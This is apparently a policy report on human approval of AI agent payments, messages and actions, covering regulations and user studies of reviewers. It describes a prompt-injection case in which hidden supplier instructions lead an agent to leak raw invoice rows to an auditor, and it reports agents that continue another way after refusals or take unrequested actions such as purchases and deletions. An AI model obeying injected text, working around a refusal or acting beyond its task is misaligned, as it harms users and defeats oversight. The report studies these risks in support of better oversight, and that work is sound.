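Payment companies are building systems in which the customer approves limits first and the agent buys later. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, if the customer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the customer digitally signs for the exact items and price. If the customer will be absent, for example because concert tickets go on sale at night, the customer signs a mandate beforehand with a maximum price, a time and other conditions. The agent can complete the purchase once those conditions are met, and the signature lets the seller and the payment company check what the customer agreed to. IMDA lists similar protocols from OpenAI and Alipay.

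The first method gives a bound approval. The second raises a harder question. Because an agent has no legal personality, the Swiss lawyer Ruggle asks in *When AI Agents Pay* when the law should treat an instruction the agent generated as the customer's own. Ruggle's example is a customer who tells an agent to book a suitable hotel in Geneva for no more than 700 francs. At that point, nobody knows which hotel the agent will choose or what it will cost. Swiss law has long accepted standing orders and direct debits, but those set the payee and the schedule in advance and leave nothing to judgement.

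Ruggle reports that Mastercard and three Swiss card companies completed one of these payments in May 2026, in which an agent chose, booked and paid for a purchase under the customer's prior consent and spending controls. A British trial of agentic payments still relied on a person's approval. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a chat in which a donor discusses a gift to the food bank charity Trussell with an agent, then sets up a direct debit. The donor approves the charity, amount and schedule in a checkout window inside the chat. GoCardless concludes that direct debits are an obvious fit for agents, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells direct debit services.

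The new EU regulation may leave little room for broad mandates. Under today's practice, a merchant can charge a stored card without fresh authentication if the customer agreed to this earlier, as with a subscription. This is called a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the Council's text does not allow an agent's purchases to be treated this way, because the agent, not the merchant, initiates the payment at the customer's request. On this reading, a customer could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself. This is one practitioner's reading of a text that was not yet law, but the distinction is sensible, because a customer who lets an agent shop anywhere does not know who will take the money, as they would when agreeing to a gym's monthly fee.

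Whether a mandate should count as approval under an action-based rule depends on the worst payment it permits. In the hotel example, the customer might end up with a bad room for 700 francs, a loss that most people giving that instruction have in effect accepted. If a manager authorises an agent to "pay suppliers up to 50,000 euros this month", the worst case is a single transfer of 50,000 euros to a fraudster, which the manager almost certainly did not mean to approve. The second mandate is a spending limit, like the cap on Terminal 3's payroll runs, and it leaves the agent to make the choice that needed checking.

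A rule could therefore accept an advance mandate if it names the payee or a short list of verified payees, sets a maximum per payment and in total, and expires soon. A person would have to approve any payment outside those terms. For open-ended shopping, where the agent is meant to choose the seller, the total should stay below the amount at which the rule would otherwise require approval. Under a limit of 1,000 euros, the hotel booking would pass, but a mandate to buy a used car from whichever dealer looks best would not. The agent could still find the car and negotiate, but the buyer would have to approve the final purchase.

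### Fixed, inflation-linked or firm-specific amounts

A fixed legal amount is easy to remember and check, but it becomes stricter as prices rise. The American reporting limit has been 10,000 dollars since the 1970s, when that was worth more than 70,000 of today's dollars. Banks filed over 20 million of these reports in 2023, many about ordinary business. A compulsory approval limit that was not adjusted for inflation would likewise add requests every year and make approval fatigue worse.

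Linking the amount to inflation would fix this, but it would mean reprogramming every harness whenever the figure changed. Adjusting it every few years to a round number would be enough. Changes in the agent's error rate may matter more than inflation. In the approval test from the previous section, the break-even amount for an unrecoverable payment was about 167 euros when the agent got 1% of payments wrong. If its error rate fell to 0.5%, that amount would double to 333 euros, just as it would if all prices doubled. An automatic link to inflation would not account for this change. In India, the regulator reviews the figure and changes it when experience suggests it should. This method can handle both problems, provided the regulator keeps reviewing the figure.

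Letting each firm choose its own limit is easiest to justify when the firm would bear the loss. In December 2025 the FCA decided to let British card providers set their own contactless limits instead of following a national limit of 100 pounds. Providers have a reason to choose carefully because they generally have to refund customers for payments a thief makes. Similarly, when the wholesaler's agent pays invoices from the wholesaler's own account, the wholesaler bears most of the loss if the limit is too high. It has much less reason to be careful with other people's money, such as customers' deposits or employees' wages. A general rule could reasonably let firms set the limit for their own funds and impose a legal maximum for other people's.

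## What do rules on outbound messages show about approval before sending?

A message has no amount, so a rule on messages needs another way to select those that require approval. Under American law, brokerage firms must have a supervisor approve promotional material before it goes to more than 25 ordinary investors, and callers who use an artificial voice usually need consent from the person they call. Neither rule would stop the wholesaler's agent from emailing a confidential file to one wrong customer. The brokerage firms' regulator wants to drop compulsory approval, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated text.

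### Counting recipients

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* divides a firm's written communications into three classes:

- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days.
- A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail investors within such a period.
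- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as public bodies, large pension plans and other brokerage firms.

Before a firm uses a retail communication, it must be approved by a registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified and registered with FINRA for that role. A retail investor is anyone who isn't an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm. The firm may send correspondence and institutional communications without prior approval if it has suitable procedures for reviewing them.

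The main exceptions to prior approval are posts in interactive online forums and texts that make no investment recommendation and don't promote the firm's products or services. FINRA's example of such a text is general commentary on the day's markets. The firm must still supervise both kinds of message as it would correspondence. It can also skip approval if another firm has filed the same text with FINRA and received a letter stating that the text appears to meet the standards.

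The count of 25 is a rough measure of stakes, since a misleading claim can do more damage if more people read it. It works badly for other mistakes, such as sending one customer's price list to a competitor, which is a serious error even with a single recipient.

The count also poses a timing problem for software. Suppose the wholesaler followed this rule, and its agent sent a promotional offer to five customers a day. The total would pass 25 on the sixth day, after 25 people had already received an unapproved promotion. The firm would have to predict the total before sending the first email. An agent makes this harder by wording each email differently. Rule 2210's definitions count the recipients of a communication but give no test for when two differently worded emails are the same communication.

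### Reviewing a selection of letters

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* lets a firm decide how much correspondence to review based on risk. The firm must have written procedures that suit its business, size, structure and customers. The procedures must identify customers' complaints, instructions, money and securities, as well as correspondence on subjects that other rules require the firm to review. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before sending it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures.

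A principal can delegate parts of the review to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it. Supervisors generally can't supervise their own work or have their pay set by the people they supervise, although FINRA allows exceptions, for example in very small firms. A wholesaler could similarly bar a sales manager from approving an AI agent's emails if the manager's bonus depends on them.

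FINRA's response to comments on these supervision rules records that two commenters thought risk-based review of correspondence and transactions would weaken supervision. FINRA's compliance figures can't show whether the commenters were right, because firms don't have to file correspondence with FINRA.

### How AI is changing the approval rule

At first, FINRA applied its rules to AI without changing them. In May 2024, it confirmed that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. A chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three classes, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

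FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 listed among the risks of AI agents that they may act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority the user intended to give them. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report also describes monitoring practices such as logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people check regularly for errors or bias. The report did not create a new duty to approve each message an agent sends.

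FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, proposes a much larger change: firms would decide, in written procedures, which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. They could still require approval for all of them. In deciding, firms would have to consider factors including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, whether it makes a recommendation, and how the firm distributes it. Research reports for retail investors would still need prior approval, and the ban on misleading statements would stay.

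FINRA gives two main reasons. Social media has blurred the line between static posts, which need approval, and interactive ones, which don't. The speed and volume of AI-generated text also make it harder to judge which standard applies, since that depends on how widely a text spreads and whether it promotes something. Some commenters also thought requiring a principal's approval was out of place when firms use AI to review communications.

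The speed at which AI writes advertisements is a reason both for and against dropping approval before sending. A principal can't read 10,000 advertisements a day, but without approval, a false claim could reach thousands of investors before anyone notices it. FINRA acknowledges that oversight of some communications may decrease, though it expects no material loss of investor protection because firms would remain fully responsible for what they send. That responsibility gives firms a reason to be careful, but an investor may still buy a product because of a false claim before the firm corrects it.

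State regulators are not convinced that now is the time for more leeway. In September, a coalition of them urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of social media and AI more closely (Corso, 2026, *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*). The comment period closed on 11 September, and FINRA would need the SEC's approval to change the rule.

The SEC did approve a separate amendment to Rule 2210 on 15 October. According to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*, once FINRA sets a starting date, firms will be able to show projected returns to investors with the resources and expertise to understand the projections' limits. Unlike the threshold of 25, this condition depends on who the recipients are rather than how many there are. A similar condition could suit agents, since a technical estimate that is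 safe to send to an engineer may mislead a consumer.

### Does approval reduce misleading messages?

FINRA's filing data offer an unusual view of what a compulsory human check leaves behind. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, some before first use and others within ten business days afterwards. A principal has to approve each one before the firm files it. FINRA's staff then check it again. FINRA reports these results for compulsory filings from 2023 to 2025:

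| Type of filing | Number | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Part of the 4,501: firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Part of the 4,501: funds compared by their own rankings | 1,315 | 13% |

If firms followed the rule, a qualified person had already approved every one of these texts. Roughly 17,000 of those filed after use still contained violations, though some violations were technical, so not all of these texts misled investors. The figures show that approval lets many faults through, but not how many it catches, because they leave out everything that principals corrected or rejected and include no comparison group of similar texts that nobody approved.

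The 69% for new firms suggests that a formal qualification doesn't make someone a reliable reviewer. New firms also have to file everything they publish widely, while established firms mostly file material on particular products, so part of the gap may come from differences in what they file. FINRA takes the high rate as a sign that its first-year reviews are useful.

FINRA's own staff took an average of 17 business days in 2025 to review texts filed before use, down from 40 in 2023. Firms must withhold some of these texts until they make the changes FINRA wants. For texts filed after first use, the average fell from 38 business days to 15. If a firm took the full ten business days to file, a misleading advertisement could therefore run for about five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA.

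FINRA gives no figure for the time principals spend on approvals or what this costs, and it asks commenters for data. The case for dropping the requirement therefore rests on a saving and a loss of protection that nobody has measured.

### When the recipient gives permission

Under US robocall law, permission comes from the person who receives the call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, has set different levels of consent for different calls:

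| Call with an artificial or prerecorded voice | Consent under the FCC's rules |
|---|---|
| Emergency call | None |
| Informational call to a home landline | None for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Informational call to a mobile phone | Express consent, which can be oral |
| Marketing call to a mobile phone or home landline | Express consent in writing |

Someone who gives a shop their mobile number for delivery updates has normally consented to calls about the delivery. Written consent requires a signed agreement, which can be electronic, authorising automated marketing calls to a stated number. The seller can't make signing it a condition of buying anything. There are further exemptions, and these requirements mostly don't apply to calls to business landlines.

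For its three-call allowance, the FCC counts the calls one person receives, because it wants to prevent pestering, whereas FINRA's threshold is based on how many people receive the same message, since its concern is misleading the public.

A recipient can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or for their actual loss if it is greater. A court can triple the $500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. In 2019, a jury found that ViSalus, a seller of weight-loss products, had made about 1.85 million unlawful calls, which came to $925 million at $500 each. In 2022, an appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider whether such a total was unconstitutionally severe.

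In January 2024, calls imitating President Biden's voice discouraged thousands of New Hampshire voters from voting in the state's primary. On 8 February, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the 1991 act. An AI agent that phones people therefore needs the same consent as a recorded call, even if it can hold a conversation. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, rather than for using an artificial voice. A consent requirement, like an approval rule, does little to prevent deliberate abuse.

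### What one consent can cover

The FCC also tried to limit what a single consent could cover. Comparison websites often ask visitors to agree to calls from a long list of "marketing partners", so someone looking for a car insurance quote could consent to calls from hundreds of companies. In December 2023, the FCC adopted a rule under which written consent would cover only one seller at a time, and only calls logically and topically related to the website where the person gave it.

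A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* on 24 January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect. The court held that the FCC had exceeded its powers, because the act requires only "prior express consent" and a person can expressly consent to calls from several companies on several subjects. The FCC removed the new wording from its rules later that year, so one signature can still cover many sellers.

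The written consent requirement is also less secure now. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act. In February 2026, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that oral consent is enough even for marketing calls. A caller in those states may win a case it would lose elsewhere. Courts can also reject the FCC's ruling that AI voices are "artificial", but they would need a good reason, because the word naturally describes a synthetic voice.

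Legislators writing a rule for agents could avoid this trouble by setting the limits of a valid approval in the statute. If the statute required only "approval", a deployer could argue that a manager had given it by once ticking a box for "all customer emails", and a regulator that demanded more might lose in court, as the FCC did.

There is no good evidence on how much the consent requirement reduces unwanted calls. Complaints about such calls to the Federal Trade Commission fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but the FCC has required written consent for marketing calls since 2013, so that requirement is unlikely to explain a fall that began eight years later. Large phone companies had to start authenticating callers' numbers in 2021, which is at least as plausible a cause. The number of complaints also depends on how willing people are to report calls.

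### The wholesaler's 25 messages

The wholesaler's agent sends 25 messages a day, five of them to new recipients. Suppose 1% of its messages are wrong and a reviewer recognises 60% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier approval test. The agent then sends a wrong message about once every four working days. If mistakes are spread evenly, the designs compare like this:

| Design | Human checks per day | Wrong messages caught |
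|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | 25, before sending | One every 7 working days |
| Approve messages to new recipients | 5, before sending | One every 33 working days |
| Review a random sample of five | 5, after sending | One every 33 working days, but too late to stop it |
| Approve promotions to more than 25 people | Usually none | None on an ordinary day |
| Obtain the recipient's consent | None at the time of sending | None of the messages with wrong content |

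With the same five checks a day, approving messages to new recipients prevents more harm than sampling. The advantage is probably larger than the table suggests, because an agent is more likely to get an address or a relationship wrong with someone it has never written to. A sensible firm would still do some of both, because sampling can catch mistakes in messages to existing contacts. If the agent quotes regular customers a discount that ended last month, reviewers who check only messages to new recipients will never see the mistake, but reviewers who sample all messages will find it within a few days.

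A recipient's consent and human approval before sending solve different problems. A customer who agrees to receive emails from the wholesaler has not agreed to receive another customer's invoices, and can't know beforehand that they are coming. The wholesaler's sales manager can spot the wrong attachment but doesn't know whether a stranger wants to hear from the firm. Both checks can miss harm to people who neither send nor receive the message. Shambaugh was the subject of the agent's article, so its readers' consent would not have helped him.

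If the agent phoned its 25 contacts on American mobile numbers, the consent customers gave with their numbers would cover most calls about existing orders. The five new contacts would probably not have consented, and each unlawful call could cost the firm 500 dollars, or 2,500 dollars a day for all five. The 1991 act doesn't cover emails. American law allows marketing emails without prior consent if recipients can opt out, while EU law generally requires consent from individuals, except from a firm's own customers.

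Private lawsuits work fairly well for enforcing consent rules because recipients usually know whether they consented, and the payment of 500 dollars makes a small grievance worth pursuing. They would work much worse for a rule requiring a supervisor to approve each message. A customer who receives a wrong price can't tell whether anyone at the wholesaler checked the email, and most unapproved emails are correct. Shoe shops and wholesalers have no regulator like FINRA, which relies on public enforcement instead. FINRA can require a firm to hand over its communications in a spot check, and the firm must keep the name of the principal who approved each retail communication.

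### Why approved templates fit agents poorly

Approving a text once and using it many times saves work, and FINRA applies this idea to filing. A firm that has filed a template doesn't have to file later versions if it changes only statistics and other non-narrative information, or adds certain factual descriptions, such as what happened in the market during the period. A fund's quarterly fact sheet is a typical case. The exclusion doesn't remove the requirement for a principal's approval.

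Templates work because the approver has seen everything except the contents of a few fields. Suppose the wholesaler approves the sentence "Your order of [quantity] boxes will arrive on [date]." The harness can compare each outgoing email with the approved text and check that the quantity and date match those in the order system. If any other word has changed, it can hold the email for a person to review.

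When an agent writes each message from scratch, the harness has nothing comparable to check. Asked to tell a customer about a late delivery, the agent might write that the boxes will arrive on Thursday and that the firm will refund the shipping costs. Nobody approved the promise of a refund. Approving the agent's instructions doesn't solve this, because the same instructions can produce a different email each time. Approving good examples doesn't either, because the next email may match their tone and still contain a new commitment.

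A second AI model could compare each draft with an approved example and flag any new promise, price or claim. That may be a useful filter, but it replaces an exact comparison with a judgement that can be wrong. FINRA accepts that generative AI can be part of a firm's system for reviewing communications if the firm vets, tests and monitors it. Under its July proposal, a firm could also take into account the qualifications of the people who supervise the AI tool. In practice, this could shift human attention from the message to the program that writes it. That would bring back the main weakness of system-based oversight, which is that a program can be reliable on average and still send a disastrous email.

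The more practical solution is to restrict what the agent writes. Suppose 15 of the wholesaler's 25 daily messages are order confirmations and delivery notices. The agent could choose the template while ordinary software fills in the fields from the firm's records, and none of the 15 would need approval. FINRA is asking firms about the difficulties of supervising similar messages, such as automatic notices of account balances and order updates. The agent would still write the other ten messages in free text. Approving all ten would take twice as many checks as the wholesaler's rule on new recipients, so the firm might require approval only for those that go to a new recipient, carry an attachment or mention a price.

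Even a delivery notice written from a template can reveal a customer's order to a competitor if it goes to the wrong address. The harness should therefore take the address from the order and hold the message if the agent supplies a different one. This makes the agent less flexible, since a customer who asks for the notice to go to a colleague covering their holiday will have to wait for an employee to agree.

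## Do people asked to approve agent actions stop the harmful ones?

People who review agents' actions stop some of the harmful ones but approve many others. In the most informative experiment so far, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary approval prompt and 24% when they saw a summary of what the action would complete. Better information therefore seems to help. Nobody has yet shown that asking for fewer approvals also helps, although much of the case for action-based rules depends on that assumption.

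### How a permitted action completes a forbidden sequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor the summary totals only. The job then goes wrong in three steps:

1. The agent reads a note from a supplier that contains hidden instructions.
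2. It follows them and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks normal. The action is forbidden because of what the agent put in the file earlier, which the approval prompt doesn't show. A bound approval wouldn't help either, because the agent sends exactly the file it said it would send to the person it named.

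Under the hypothetical wholesaler's rule, the agent wouldn't even need to request approval, because staff can undo copying rows into a new file and the firm has written to its auditor before. This resembles the invoice that an agent splits into six payments, except that a cumulative cap can limit the total in euros, and there is no similar total for confidential information.

To catch such a sequence, software has to track where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues' tool records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the tool lists everything the agent read to produce it as a possible source, even if the agent copied only part of that material. The reviewer can then see that the attachment contains, or may contain, raw invoice rows.

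### What 80 volunteers approved

Hossain and colleagues tested whether this history helps reviewers. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. After two practice rounds, each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent that worked on email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were harmless and six broke the user's instructions. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, 240 per screen.

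| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as in the log, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

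Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description, and reorganising the same facts into a summary reduced them by another 8.3 points. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated benefit of the summary was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The summary probably helps, but it could have no effect or slightly increase unsafe approvals.

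The volunteers also became a little more reluctant to approve harmless actions as they saw more information about each one, so some of their extra caution was indiscriminate. But the share of correct decisions rose from 68.3% with the short description to 80.8% with the summary. The earlier approval test used 60% for *q*, the share of wrong actions a reviewer stops. That figure is between the results for the exact details and the full log.

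Missing history doesn't easily explain some of the mistakes. In a third of the unsafe requests, the violation was visible in the request itself, such as a recipient the user had prohibited. Volunteers with the log approved 10 of 40 such requests, and those with the summary approved seven of 40. Some other violations depended on a chain of several files, each built from the one before. Each group approved seven of 30 of those, so the summary made no visible difference where the history was most complicated. These subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions.

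The experiment has other limits. Hossain and colleagues did not publish an analysis plan before seeing the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. The volunteers were not professional reviewers and had nothing to lose by approving a bad request. Most importantly, half of the requests were unsafe, while a real reviewer might go weeks without seeing one.

That last point changes what the percentages would mean at the wholesaler. Suppose ten in every 1,000 requests are wrong and its staff behave like the volunteers:

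| Per 1,000 requests | Short description | Summary of combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions approved (of 10) | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Correct actions refused (of 990) | 83 | 140 |

No firm would tolerate 140 unnecessary refusals for long. Staff would soon learn that most requests are fine and approve more of them, including harmful ones. In a workplace where harmful requests are rare, staff may therefore do worse than the volunteers' 24%.

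### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue and automation bias both lead people to approve actions they should have refused. Fatigue builds up with repetition. Someone who has approved 40 harmless requests expects the 41st to be harmless too and stops reading. Automation bias can affect even the first request. If the agent writes "price checked against the purchase order" under a payment, an employee may believe it and never open the order.

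Fewer approval requests should reduce fatigue, but they don't change how much a reviewer trusts the machine. Fatigue probably didn't cause the volunteers' errors, since each made only 12 decisions, in sessions of about 20 minutes.

A better screen can even create automation bias. Hossain and colleagues point out that reviewers who use their summary are relying on the software that wrote it, so a confident but wrong summary could mislead people more than having no summary. They suggest testing whether reviewers notice deliberately false summaries, but they have not run the experiment.

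Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. They note that one ordinary programming task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of requests.

How people cope with this is the subject of Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

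- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said that when he had a three-hour deadline, he read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, and they probably overstate how careful people are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which gives some support for selecting actions for approval by type.

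*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people read requests closely, although the heaviest users of agents may be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve requests without doing so.

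Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage. The user's review, or its absence, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and some reports involved both problems.

In most of the 105 cases, the approval checkpoint was switched off. A compulsory rule could prevent that for the actions on its list, but it wouldn't help the 31 users who faced a prompt they could not interpret. Because people mostly report disasters, the collection can't show how often review works.

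### Attention as a limited budget

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about every action may be less safe than asking about fewer. Turan (2026) models this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In this model, an AI gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person, who catches every dangerous one until the number of requests exceeds a fixed capacity. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

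With a capacity of 25, for instance, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action at the 25th request, but has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately difficult. He had labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
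|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review was always worse than sending a selection. With a higher risk-score threshold, a few dangerous actions go unreviewed, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the others.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed. He did not measure the two-point decline, the 20% minimum or the capacity on real people. His model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas the volunteers in the approval experiment missed between a quarter and a half of unsafe actions within a dozen decisions. Two-thirds of the actions in his set were dangerous, which partly explains why reviewing such a high share of them worked best.

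The model still helps show what an action-based rule assumes. If the wholesaler's reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests a day, 11 requests are well within it. If the reviewer had to review all 1,000 tool calls, under the model they would catch about 24% of the harmful ones, assuming these are spread evenly over the day. The exact figure means little, but real fatigue would have to be far milder than this for the blanket rule to do better.

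### Can an approval rule make things worse?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks human oversight has problems beyond tired reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that make people oversee software used in public decisions. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to the software when it is wrong and override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can introduce a doubtful algorithm and reassure the public that a human has the last word, and the agency and its supplier can then blame that human when something goes wrong.

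Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review of both before the agency adopts the algorithm. Li and colleagues cite his article for its doubts about requiring human oversight without a tested way for people and AI to work together. They also warn that reviewers who lack the evidence, time or power to act may take a disproportionate share of the blame.

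The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose a software company persuades the wholesaler to accept a less reliable agent by arguing that an employee will review every large payment. If the employee approves 55% of the wrong payments, as the volunteers did with the short description, an agent that makes twice as many mistakes leaves the wholesaler slightly worse off than a better agent with no review. With the summary screen, the agent would have to make more than four times as many mistakes to leave the wholesaler worse off. How much Green's objection matters therefore depends on how good the review is and how much firms lower their standards for agents because of it. There are no good data on either for agents that make payments.

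A defender of approval rules can reply that Green was writing about a harder task, since an employee can open an invoice and check the account number, whereas nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. An action-based rule would also produce far fewer requests than blanket oversight, and the firm could use the effort it saves to inform the reviewer better. This reply assumes that better information and fewer requests each improve review, but the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

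There is fairly good evidence that better information helps reviewers. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% when volunteers saw the user's instructions and the full log. That is a large difference even for groups of 20, but Hossain and colleagues gave a credible interval only for the comparison between the log and the summary.

The case for fewer requests is weaker. The closest test comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, Yan asked 113 Americans who don't work in the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The participants worked under one of three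 arrangements:

| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The screening model let eight harmless actions through without asking and left all seven unrequested actions for the participant to decide. This cut the number of approval requests from 18 to ten and is roughly what a good action-based rule would do. Yet participants approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than people who saw all 18 requests. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that screening does harm, but there was also no sign of the expected improvement.

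The result doesn't refute the idea either, because eighteen decisions are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could hardly detect relief from fatigue. Unrequested actions also aren't necessarily harmful. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many real travellers would welcome. The deletion is a better example of what a rule is meant to catch, and about 35% of those asked to approve every action let it go ahead.

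The participants who wrote their own rules did worst. For each of four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they could allow the agent to act, require it to ask first, or forbid it to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

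After adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the screening group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with its own rules, but excluding those recruits gave a similar result. It is unclear why this group was so permissive. Writing the rules may have made them feel the risky part was already settled. They didn't report feeling less in control than the others.

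An approval rule prescribes "ask", which is uncomfortable for a legislator because the protection then depends entirely on what a person decides when asked. A ban protects better when the job never requires the action. In Yan's simulation, both requests to read private data went beyond the task, so answering "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only ten of 35 participants did so.

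### What an approval request should show

Hossain and colleagues designed their summary screen around four principles, which would also suit the wholesaler's payments and messages:

- Show the user's original instruction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- Make it a bound approval, based on a record of the action that the agent can't influence.
- Explain in one statement what the action and the earlier steps achieve together.
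- Link each claim to the evidence for it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the screen shows the quoted restriction to summary totals. Then, directly above the buttons, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor, without labeling this a violation. The reviewer has to compare the two statements, which takes some effort but leaves less room for automation bias than a red warning that people learn either to obey or to ignore.

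Salerno and colleagues would also include in each approval request whether the action can be undone, and how. For example, a reviewer deciding whether to approve a folder's deletion might see that a confirmed backup from last night contains all but three of its files. Reviewers could then spend more time on the deletions that matter.

They also found that a refusal can be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting his refusals. An agent denied access to a password file can reasonably look for a way to work without the password, but it shouldn't look for another copy. A request should therefore let the reviewer choose between refusing one step and ruling out the whole approach, and the harness would have to enforce that choice.

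Some requests need not reach a person. Hossain and colleagues also let their software block whatever it recognised as a violation or couldn't assess. They ran two small AI models through 120 attacks each. The number of runs in which a forbidden action took place fell from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. This compares well with the volunteers, though the two tests used different cases and the software had complete records. When part of the records was missing, blocking everything uncertain cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. A person is most useful in those uncertain cases, because an employee can phone the auditor, which a monitor can't do.

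### How to measure a checkpoint

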